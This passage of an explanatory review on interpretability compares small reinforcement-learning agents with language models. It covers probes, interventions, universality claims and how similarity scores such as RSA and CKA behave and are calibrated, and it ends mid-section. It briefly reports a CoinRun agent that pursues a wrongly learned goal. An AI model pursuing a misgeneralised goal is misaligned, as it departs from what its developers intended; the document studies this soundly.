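# Do small reinforcement-learning agents and large language models share internal structure?

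## Small agents, language models and the claim that they share internal structure

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers record the numbers inside a network, work out which ones carry which information, and change some to see what happens. Most of this work is now on large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. A smaller part is on reinforcement-learning agents, which choose actions in a maze, a puzzle or a video game. The agents studied are networks with at most millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

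Researchers have reported maps of the surroundings, plans for later moves and estimates of future reward in both small reinforcement-learning agents and large language models. The two kinds of network may share an internal structure, or researchers may only be using the same words for different things. The answer matters because researchers would like to use small agents, which are far easier to analyse, as stand-ins for language models.

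### What is inside a network

A network is a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Together they form a vector, which is the network's representation of that input at that layer. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Each of the agent's three layers has 32 numbers for every square of an 8-by-8 board, so the representation of a board at one layer is a vector of 2,048 numbers.

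A single number in such a vector often means little on its own. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, describes one neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The essay therefore treats a feature, the basic thing a network represents, as a direction in the vector space, which is a weighted mix of neurons and may or may not match a single neuron. The essay calls a set of features and the weights that connect them a circuit.

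Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its own result back in:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

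Attention moves information between tokens. For example, if a story names Maria in its first line, an attention head can copy information about her to the position of a later "she". The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately.

Elhage and colleagues point out that because the residual stream is a plain sum, one could rotate it, and rotate every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. The stream's axes are therefore arbitrary, and coordinate 17 in one model has no natural counterpart in another. Anyone comparing two transformers has to look for something that rotation doesn't change, such as the pattern of similarities among their representations of different inputs.

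### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually test whether a representation contains a piece of information by training a probe, a simple classifier (most often linear) that predicts the information from activations. Bush and colleagues trained one to predict whether the Sokoban agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction, from the agent's 32 activations for that square. The probe had only 160 parameters, which limited its ability to solve the puzzle itself, and it performed far better than a probe given only the raw board.

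The comparison with the raw board matters because a good probe score can mislead. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, notes that probes can recover a surprising amount of information from networks with random weights, and that a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones. Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

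Interventions are the remedy for that. A researcher changes the activations while the network is running and watches what it does. Bush and colleagues, for example, altered the plan in the Sokoban agent's activations and found that they could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a plan of their choosing. Another common intervention deletes information. If a probe reads a property along the direction *w*, the researcher replaces the activation vector *h* with

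*h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

which removes whatever part of *h* lay along *w*. If the network then does worse, it was using something in that direction. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

### How agents and language models learn

A reinforcement-learning agent is in a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the agent's network so that the policy collects as much discounted reward as possible, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

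*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard examples of the two main approaches to deep reinforcement learning. DQN is value-based. Its network estimates the total discounted reward that will follow each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO is a policy-gradient method. Its training directly raises the probability of actions that turned out well, and uses a value estimate only to make those adjustments less noisy.

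Some small agents are trained without reward. Their makers use an exact solver or a stronger player to work out the best action for each state, then train the network to imitate it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, proposed a variant in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems he began publishing in December 2022. He suggested training a second network to copy a finished agent's outputs. He guessed that the two networks would contain similar circuits, but that the original would also have "vestigial organs", machinery that helped early in training and is now obsolete. If he is right, an imitator is easier to interpret than an agent trained on reward, but a poorer guide to how reward shapes a network.

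A language model also starts with a kind of imitation, learning to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning to fit the model to human preferences and improve its formal reasoning. A present-day language model has therefore had some of the training that defines an agent, along with a great deal that no small agent has had. Bush and colleagues liken their Sokoban agent's revision of bad plans to the self-correction of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mainly by reinforcement learning. However, they examined the internals of only the Sokoban agent, so the comparison relies on DeepSeek-R1's behaviour.

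### The distance between them

A claim that small reinforcement-learning agents and large language models share internal structure has to hold across large differences in architecture, objective, data and scale. Othello-GPT falls somewhere between the two. It is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from bare lists of moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that it keeps a representation of the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) stresses that it learned to make legal moves, whereas a system like AlphaZero learns to win. Llama 3.1-8B, which Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) examine in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, is an example of a large language model.

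| Network | Architecture | Objective | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent (Bush and colleagues) | Convolutional and recurrent, 3 layers, 32 channels | Reward | Symbolic 8×8 boards |
| Maze agents (Halvagal and colleagues) | 2 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | Reward, through DQN or PPO | Top-down pictures of a maze |
| Othello-GPT | Transformer, 8 layers, 512 dimensions | Next legal move | Lists of moves, 60 possible tokens |
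| Llama 3.1-8B (Lan and colleagues) | Transformer, 32 layers, 4,096 dimensions | Next token | Text |

Neither reward-trained network in the table is a transformer, and small agents in the literature often aren't. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of a grid, and a recurrent one carries a memory from step to step. In the Sokoban agent, each square of the board has its own place in the activations because convolution more or less builds that in, whereas a language model would have to learn any such map.

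A researcher who compares one of these agents with a language model therefore changes several things at once. If the two differ internally, the researcher can't tell which change was responsible. A match is more impressive because it holds despite so many differences, but it is no easier to explain. It may come more from the inputs than from training, for instance when both networks receive descriptions of the same maze.

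Changing a single factor in training can probably change a network's internal structure. Halvagal and colleagues trained DQN and PPO on the same maze with the same architecture up to the output heads. DQN came to represent places alike when they played equivalent roles in the maze, while PPO grouped places that called for the same action. This difference comes from the objective alone. Data can also have an effect, as *Emergent World Representations* describes "dramatic differences" between two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on synthetic games and the other on championship games. However, Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on the same task, and all seven learned the board layout with highly similar features. But all seven are transformers trained to predict moves, so the comparison doesn't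 cover the largest differences, those in architecture and objective.

### The universality claim

Universality is the idea that separately trained networks end up alike. Its best-known version is the last of three claims that Olah and colleagues made in 2020 and labelled speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence came from image classifiers. They had found curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns, in four networks with different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), and a couple of such low-level features in models trained on photographs of places instead of the usual objects.

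They called this evidence anecdotal and described what better evidence would look like. Researchers would first have to show that the same feature forms in many models, and not just a correlated one. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies are different features, but they fire on many of the same pictures. Researchers would then have to show that the same weights connect the features in each model. Most comparisons between agents and language models fall far short of this demanding standard.

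Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguished two versions of the claim in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that there are common principles, but each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Their experiments on small networks that learn to combine elements of mathematical groups gave evidence for the weak version and against the strong one.

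Barez and colleagues later used the terms differently. They define weak universality as models converging on the same algorithms or computational patterns, and strong universality as their representations converging on a shared form. Two networks with matching representations and different circuits would be strongly universal by this definition but would fail Chughtai and colleagues' test. Barez and colleagues think the weak version is better supported.

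Definitions also differ in what they allow to vary, which matters more for this question. Chughtai and colleagues refer to models trained in similar ways, but small agents and language models are trained differently. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) defines universality as the recurrence of features and circuits across architectures. Olah and colleagues' wording, "models and tasks", is the broadest. A claim about small agents and language models needs a definition at least that broad, and evidence that language models resemble one another is not enough to support it.

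### Four things two networks could share

"Shared structure" can refer to at least four different things, and a study that establishes one of them may say nothing about the rest.

The least demanding version of the claim is that both networks encode the same variable. For example, one probe might decode the position of a wall from an agent's activations, and another might decode it from a language model's. Any network that does well at a task where walls matter is likely to encode them somehow, so such a match is unsurprising, but most comparisons have to begin there.

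Networks can also be compared by the geometry in which they encode the variable, meaning which states lie close together and in what arrangement. Earlier work that Lan and colleagues cite found features for the months of the year arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B. The DQN and PPO agents show that geometry can differ between networks that solve the same maze equally well.

Two networks might encode the same variable in the same arrangement and still differ in how they use it. One might search its map for a route, while the other has memorised which way to turn at each junction and doesn't use its map. These networks would not share a mechanism, which only interventions or a detailed reading of the circuits can reveal. Shared mechanisms matter most to anyone hoping to predict or control a language model's behaviour.

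The last candidate is the arrangement of stages across layers. *200 COP in MI* suggests thinking of a network as sensory neurons, then analysis, then motor neurons. A Pong player, for example, would turn pixels into the ball's position and speed, decide what to do, and convert the decision into a move. Nanda adds that the picture applies to models in general and that real networks are messier. Something similar appears in language models. According to Barez and colleagues, one recent decoding method finds readable concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly between about 38% and 92% of the way through its layers. It finds noise before that range and little beyond the upcoming output after it. In the Sokoban agent, by contrast, probes for the agent's plans worked almost equally well at all three layers, and Bush and colleagues suspect that each layer refines the same plan. The two measurements are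 too different to show whether the agent and the language model share the same stages. Even a rough match would be weak evidence of a deeper similarity, because every network must begin at its input and finish at its output.

### Why transfer would be useful

Chughtai and colleagues write that if universality holds, insights from small models will carry over to the state-of-the-art models that people use. If it fails, they think researchers should focus on automated methods that can interpret large models directly. Olah and colleagues allow for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and researchers must learn others separately for each model.

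Small agents are attractive to researchers partly because studying them takes less computing power. Barez and colleagues report that training one kind of circuit-tracing tool on a language model of 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of GPU time, and the largest models are far bigger. A small agent's designers also know the rules of its world, what they rewarded, and sometimes exactly how its learning went wrong. *200 COP in MI* describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still played competently but went to the old spot. This makes it a very good example for studying what a wrongly learned goal looks like inside a network, though it can shed light on language models only if wrongly learned goals look at least somewhat similar in them.

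Methods may transfer from small agents to language models even when findings do not. For example, a procedure for training probes and checking them with interventions could work on a language model even if the plans it finds there have nothing in common with a Sokoban agent's. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted several transformer techniques, with varying success, to recurrent designs such as Mamba and RWKV. However, those techniques came from work on language models, and the case for small agents as test beds depends on methods transferring from small agents to language models.

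## How similarity scores between networks work and why they disagree

Researchers usually test whether two networks arrange their representations in the same way by computing a similarity score, a single number based on both networks' activations for the same inputs. Many such scores exist, and the choice among them can greatly affect the conclusion. Since 2024, several groups have applied different scores to largely the same vision and language models and reached conflicting conclusions about what those models share.

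### Why coordinates don't match up

Other networks besides transformers also have arbitrary coordinates. If a researcher swaps two neurons in a layer of any network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before. Training is also no more likely to produce one version than the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if a network's random starting weights favour no direction, rotating its activations doesn't change the distribution of paths that training can take.

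A useful score should stay the same when someone rotates or reflects a representation, or multiplies all of it by a constant. Kornblith and colleagues argue that it should not stay the same under every invertible linear map, since such a map can stretch some directions and squash others. A score that did would give the same result for any representation with at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, so it couldn't tell networks apart on a small test set. It would also discard information about which directions vary most, which matters because networks that start from different random weights tend to develop similar ones.

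To compare networks that don't share coordinates, researchers can compare inputs with one another inside each network, then compare the two sets of results. This requires matching inputs. For a vision model and a language model, a matching pair is often a photograph and its caption. For an agent and a language model, it might be a picture of a maze and a written description of it.

### Three common scores

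Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, starts with a table of distances *D* for each network, with an entry for every pair of inputs. The score is the correlation between the two tables:

RSA(A, B) = correlation of *D*ᴬ(*i*, *j*) with *D*ᴮ(*i*, *j*), over all pairs *i* < *j*

Researchers using representational similarity analysis (RSA) vary both the distance measure and the type of correlation. A Pearson correlation uses the distances themselves, while a Spearman correlation uses only their ranks, so a distortion that keeps the distances in order does not change the Spearman score. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) uses Spearman. Researchers have also used RSA to compare small agents with language models.

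Kornblith and colleagues proposed linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) for neural networks. Let *X* be a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron of the first network, and let *Y* be the same for the second. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The top line adds up the squared dot products between every neuron of one network and every neuron of the other. It also equals the sum of products of matching entries in *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ, the two networks' tables of inner products between inputs. CKA is therefore the cosine between those tables, and runs from 0 to 1.

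Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap needs only a list, for each input *i*, of the *k* inputs that lie closest to it. Writing *N*ᴬ(*i*) and *N*ᴮ(*i*) for the lists in the two networks,

overlap(A, B) = average over *i* of |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*

A score of 0.3 with *k* = 10 means that the networks agree on three neighbours out of ten.

| Score | What it compares | Changes that leave it the same |
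|---|---|---|
| RSA, Pearson | Distances between all pairs | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling |
| RSA, Spearman | Order of those distances | The same, and any distortion that keeps the order |
| Linear CKA | Inner products after centring | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling |
| Neighbour overlap | Each input's *k* nearest neighbours | Anything that keeps the neighbours |

### A worked example

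Suppose a world has only four states. Network A places them at the corners of a unit square, with state 1 at (0, 0), state 2 at (1, 0), state 3 at (0, 1) and state 4 at (1, 1). Network B has the same square, rotated and twice as large. Network C keeps only the first coordinate, so states 1 and 3 both sit at 0 while states 2 and 4 both sit at 1. The squared distances are:

| Pair of states | A | B | C |
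|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Column B is four times column A, so RSA with a Pearson correlation gives A and B a score of 1. For A and C, the column means are 4/3 and 2/3. The products of the deviations from those means sum to 2/3, and the squared deviations sum to 4/3 in each column, so the correlation is (2/3) / (4/3) = 0.5.

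For CKA, centring turns every coordinate of A into +½ or −½. *X*ᵀ*X* is then the 2-by-2 identity matrix, whose size is √2. Network C's matrix *Y* has a single column, with *Y*ᵀ*Y* = 1 and *Y*ᵀ*X* = (1, 0), so its CKA with A is 1/√2, or 0.71. The CKA of A and B is 8 / (√2 × 4√2) = 1.

Both scores correctly show that A and B have the same shape and that C has a different one. However, the scores for A and C are 0.5 and 0.71, so a value that is high on one scale may not be high on the other. The scores also don't show which coordinate C lost. A fourth network D that kept only the second coordinate would get the same scores with A as C does, but C and D would have a CKA of 0 with each other because they have nothing in common. So two networks can each resemble a third quite closely without resembling each other at all. To learn what C represents, a researcher would have to train a probe for each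 coordinate.

### What else moves a score

Similarity scores depend on the inputs as well as the networks. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words and found more neighbour overlap for frequent words than for rare ones. They think networks represent rare words more noisily because the networks have seen fewer examples of them. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested a claim that image classifiers become alike when trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a network. Four different scores all rose with robustness on the ImageNet1k dataset, but three of the four had no significant relation with it on ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10. The classifiers'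 predictions for ordinary images agreed less as robustness increased, so similar representations didn't guarantee similar behaviour.

How inputs are matched can also make scores disagree. One image may have many correct captions, and one caption may fit many images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the networks fixed and added up to a dozen alternatives on one side of a set of image–text pairs. Overlap fell, even though any caption or image from the right group counted as a match. An image's nearest neighbour was often another image for the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour still belonged to a different image. The same could happen with mazes, since people can describe one maze in many ways.

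A few strong directions can dominate a score. Using photographs from ImageNet and long captions for them, Koepke and colleagues found that CKA between vision and language models was 83–92% of the CKA between two vision models, but RSA was only 51–58% of the corresponding value. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA between the two kinds of model was 0.75 with only those three directions and fell to 0.55 with all directions included. The weaker directions weren't noise, because adding them brought each network steadily closer to its own full representation. The two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the finer details differently, and CKA mostly measures the broad categories.

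Preparing the data differently can also change the result. Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, so if all of a network's activations share a large average, every pair of inputs looks alike. Bangachev and colleagues found that subtracting this average consistently raised alignment between models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that data preparation can even reverse a trend. They studied whether larger models in the BLOOMZ family of language models align more closely with vision models. When they clipped extreme activations and then scaled every vector to length 1, the correlation between size and alignment at middle layers was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without the clipping, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92.

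Small test sets inflate CKA. If a researcher pairs the inputs of two networks at random, there is no real relationship left to find, but the average CKA is still

√(*P*ᴬ × *P*ᴮ) / (*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of inputs and *P* is a network's effective dimension. The effective dimension is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and *d* if it is spread evenly over *d* directions. With 1,024 inputs and effective dimensions of 200, unrelated networks get a CKA of about 0.20. With only 200 maze states, effective dimensions of 50 are enough for 0.25. The chance level of neighbour overlap is *k* / (*n* − 1), which is just under 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs and doesn't depend on the networks at all. A wider model can therefore seem more similar to others by CKA merely because it is wider, while neighbour overlap largely avoids the problem.

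Searching for the best-matching layers adds to the problem because it can produce a high score by chance. Researchers seldom know in advance which layers correspond, so they often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For a 24-layer model and a 32-layer model, that means picking the highest of 768 scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, simulated pairs of networks made entirely of random numbers and found that the highest CKA rose with the number of layers.

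### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to measure the chance level directly. They keep the first network's inputs in order, shuffle those of the second so that each photograph is paired with some other photograph's caption, and compute the score again. They repeat this a few hundred times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is then

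max(0, (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ))

where *s* is the original score. A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect 1 stays 1. For example, a raw CKA of 0.30 becomes 0.125 if the threshold is 0.20, and 0.03 if it is 0.28. When the reported score is the best over all layer pairs, the researcher applies the same shuffle to every layer and takes the best score in each shuffle too, so that the threshold allows for the search.

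The four-state world has too few inputs for a high CKA score to be good evidence of a relationship. There are 24 ways to match C's states with A's, and two thirds of them give a CKA of 0.71, so C's score is no evidence that it is related to A. Even the perfect score of A and B appears in a third of matchings, because a square has many symmetries.

Calibration rules out only the possibility that two networks are completely unrelated. Two networks that receive the same mazes will usually pass, because both sets of activations depend on the maze and shuffling breaks that link. Passing doesn't mean that training made the networks alike, and in some comparisons untrained networks score higher than trained ones.

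### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Images and texts are like the shadows, and according to the hypothesis, a network that learns enough from either will recover the reality behind them.

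Part of the evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is that strong vision models resemble one another. The paper grouped 78 vision models with various designs and objectives by their performance on a set of standard visual tasks, and found more neighbour overlap within the stronger groups. It also compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. This is surprising because the language models had learned from text alone.

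Despite this trend, the level of agreement is low. Koepke and colleagues repeated the measurement with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA on the original 1,024 image–caption pairs. With *k* = 10 the overlap was 0.135, so the models agreed on average on fewer than two neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 neighbours out of ten by chance.

The hypothesis as worded allows for any objective and any data, so it would cover a Sokoban agent, but the evidence comes only from models that process images or text, none of which learned to act. That evidence would support a claim about small agents only if convergence extended to networks that are both very small and trained on very little of the world, and Huh and colleagues expect convergence to come with scale and diverse data.

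### Calibrated scores and larger test sets

Gröger and colleagues applied their calibration to the same 1,024 pairs, using 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. Some of the representations had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs, so chance levels for CKA were high. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For Procrustes distance (how far apart two representations remain after the best rotation), which also uses the whole arrangement of inputs, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85.

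They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near which, but not on the distances between close neighbours or the overall arrangement. Their narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis is that networks come to share only local neighbourhoods.

However, a neighbourhood of ten among 1,024 inputs may not be very local. It contains the nearest 1%, which on a small and varied set of pictures may mean little more than "other vehicles". Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours in much larger collections, of one million and then 15 million image–text pairs. With *k* = 10, overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 on the largest set. With *k* = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When they let *k* grow so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the overlap was stable.

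The proposed explanation is that a bigger collection contains better neighbours for each network, and these differ between networks. For a photograph of a car, a vision model's nearest neighbour may be another car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Both matches are sensible. A small set lacks these alternatives, so the nearest neighbour for both networks is whichever car is available.

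Two further results suggest that the score doesn't fully explain the collapse. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 on the same large collections. Longer captions helped, but most of the gain came within the first 100–250 words, so missing detail in the text isn't the whole problem. On a million pairs, stronger language models were no longer closer to the vision model when *k* = 10, but the trend returned when *k* covered the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs and found that alignment had levelled off among recent models that do better on reasoning benchmarks.

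*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection to the Aristotelian view. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Their disagreement might therefore come entirely from how they treat distances, rather than from the difference between local and global scale.

To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global score that ignores distances, so they used minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree joins all the inputs into one connected network with the smallest possible total length of links. For *n* inputs this takes *n* − 1 links. The score is the share of those links that two models have in common, regardless of length. Across the 204 model pairs, it closely tracked neighbour overlap (rank correlation 0.968), and it too tended to increase with the models' size.

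They then made both scores depend on distance by giving each shared link or neighbour a weight:

weight = exp(−|log *D*ᴬ − log *D*ᴮ| / τ)

Here *D*ᴬ and *D*ᴮ are the two models' distances after putting them on a common scale, and τ (unrelated to the threshold above) sets the tolerance. At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length cuts the weight to about 0.39. The neighbour score then fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. At τ = 0.01, both fell to under 6%. You and colleagues acknowledge that any such weighting must lower the scores. It is more telling that the upward trend with model size also flattened for both scores. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the inputs are.

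### Ordering the criteria

By the autumn of 2026 there were four accounts of what vision and language models share: a whole model of reality, local neighbourhoods, coarse categories, and a global pattern of links. Shi and colleagues argue that much of the conflict comes from testing networks against criteria of different strength. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of networks that meets the first also meets the second.

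The strictest criterion requires two networks to have the same distance between every pair of inputs. A slightly weaker criterion, which a CKA of 1 requires, is that the distances match up to a common scale. A still weaker one is that the distances have the same order, from shortest to longest. Networks that share this order must also share every input's neighbours and the spanning tree, but sharing either the neighbours or the tree doesn't guarantee sharing the other. The Platonic hypothesis is a claim about the strictest end of this ordering, while Huh and colleagues' evidence comes from neighbour overlap, near the weakest end.

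Shi and colleagues used the ordering to analyse each of the later results. They tested the collapse of neighbour overlap on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned images. With *k* = 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on the smallest set to 0.0085 on the largest. The ten nearest neighbours lie much closer to each input in larger sets, so part of the fall comes from testing finer distinctions. As in Koepke and colleagues' study, overlap was nearly stable when *k* was a fixed share of the set. But copies of one language model, Pythia-410M, trained from different random seeds showed almost no such fall. Vision and language models therefore do differ on fine distinctions that copies of the same model share, which is consistent with Koepke and colleagues' results.

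Much of a spanning tree reflects local structure, because the tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it. Among the links that vision and language models shared, about 88% were of this kind. Tree overlap therefore largely repeats neighbour overlap with *k* = 1, which helps to explain the correlation of 0.968. The remaining links, which connect separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs. But Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that these links match more often in larger models, and You and colleagues' claim of global convergence depends on such an increase.

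The argument over calibration is harder to settle. Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best-layer CKA with vision models, in four families of language models:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
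| Pythia | 70 million–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In LLaMA-1, calibration turned a rising trend into a falling one. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the search for the best layer. The shuffling threshold is set by the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the best real match. If larger models have a layer with a very high effective dimension, the threshold can rise faster than the score, and the trend disappears or reverses even if the models' real similarity is growing. In Pythia, the score rose faster than the threshold, so the trend remained. Neighbour overlap has the same chance level at every layer, so calibration barely affected its trend in any family.

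The LLaMA-1 reversal is striking, but it and the OpenLLaMA result each rest on only three model sizes. With three sizes, no trend can be statistically significant, since even a perfect ordering has a one-in-six probability of arising by chance. The Pythia family is better evidence in this respect, and there the drop that Shi and colleagues had predicted didn't happen. Their results do show that the calibration procedure can cause the loss of the CKA trend. When they fixed the layer beforehand, at the middle or the end of the network, calibrated CKA kept the sign of its trend in all four families. This doesn't prove global convergence, because the result relied on clipping extreme activations, and the BLOOMZ trends reversed without clipping. Shi and colleagues leave the question open, which seems right.

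Shi and colleagues also found that the models differ in the order of their distances as well as in the sizes. If only the sizes differed, for instance because one model compressed the long distances, neighbour overlap would be perfect and CKA could still be low, which would reconcile the results. To test this, they fitted curves that convert one model's distances into the other's in 136 vision–language pairs. A curve of any order-preserving shape accounted for at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line did.

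*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique of the hypothesis, raises an objection that no choice of score would answer. It argues that similar geometry doesn't establish that two networks represent the same thing, because without an account of what determines a representation's content, a spurious correlation may be mistaken for a shared representation. The paper suggests analysing what networks do with their representations in tasks, and interventions on small agents are one way to do this.

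### Agreement among language models

The most detailed recent comparison among language models is Wu and Khosla's, from October 2026. Their 16 models include older BERT-style encoders, versions of GPT-2, and models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. To compare local and global agreement on a single scale, they weighted RSA so that it could count only pairs of sentences that are close neighbours in at least one of the two models. On web text, RSA fell from about 0.53 over all pairs to about 0.31 when neighbourhoods covered 20% of the sentences, and to about 0.10 when they covered 0.5%.

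This result and the Aristotelian view can both hold, though they look opposed, because Gröger and colleagues asked whether agreement grows with capability, not whether it is higher locally or globally. Part of the gap between local and global agreement may also be statistical, since close neighbours have a narrow range of distances, which tends to lower any correlation. Wu and Khosla show with an artificial example that local agreement can exceed global agreement on their measure, but this doesn't rule out the statistical effect in real models.

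The inputs affect a similarity score at least as much as the scale does. Koepke and colleagues found RSA of 0.94 to 0.98 between language models on captions of objects from the same category, while Wu and Khosla found 0.53 on web text. The studies used different models as well as different texts, so the two figures can't both describe how similar language models are in general.

Wu and Khosla also tested which properties of a sentence the agreement depends on. They compared one model's distances between ordinary sentences with another model's distances between those sentences and altered versions. Changes such as "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" to "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel" cut RSA from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", made hardly any difference. On sentences like these,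 most of the measured agreement came from shared vocabulary. Two models can therefore have a high overall score even if they represent who advised whom very differently. Similarly, an agent and a language model could represent the objects in a maze in similar ways but differ on where the player should go.

Some of the similarity came from meaning. When Wu and Khosla paraphrased the sentences given to the second model, the RSA score fell only from 0.47 to 0.44, but when they scrambled the words it fell to 0.22. In another test, they gave both models the same lists of invented non-words and still got a score of 0.31. Similar spelling or similar architecture may be enough to produce that much agreement. A comparison between an agent and a language model needs a control like this, such as mazes with scrambled walls and objects, before a score of 0.3 counts as evidence that both networks represent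 the task.

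## Whether similar representations can be exchanged between models

Similarity scores compare two networks' activations but don't test how either network uses them. A stronger test is to put one network's activations into another and see whether the second network can use them.

### How an exchange works

To transfer a representation from a donor network to a recipient network, researchers run both on the same inputs, record the activations at one layer of each, and fit a map that converts the donor's activations into the recipient's. They then convert the donor's activation for an input not used in the fitting and write it over the recipient's activation partway through a run. If the recipient's output changes to suit the new input, its later layers can use the donor's representation.

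A very flexible map could perform some of the computation that the recipient is supposed to do. This is a concern with model stitching, an older test in which researchers train a layer to connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. If the combined network performs well, the connecting layer may be partly responsible. A rotation raises less concern because it preserves every distance and angle.

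The usual choice is the Procrustes rotation. Let *Z*ᴬ and *Z*ᴮ hold the donor's and recipient's activations, with one column per input, after subtracting the averages μᴬ and μᴮ. The Procrustes rotation is the *R* that brings *RZ*ᴬ as close as possible to *Z*ᴮ, and a standard decomposition gives it directly:

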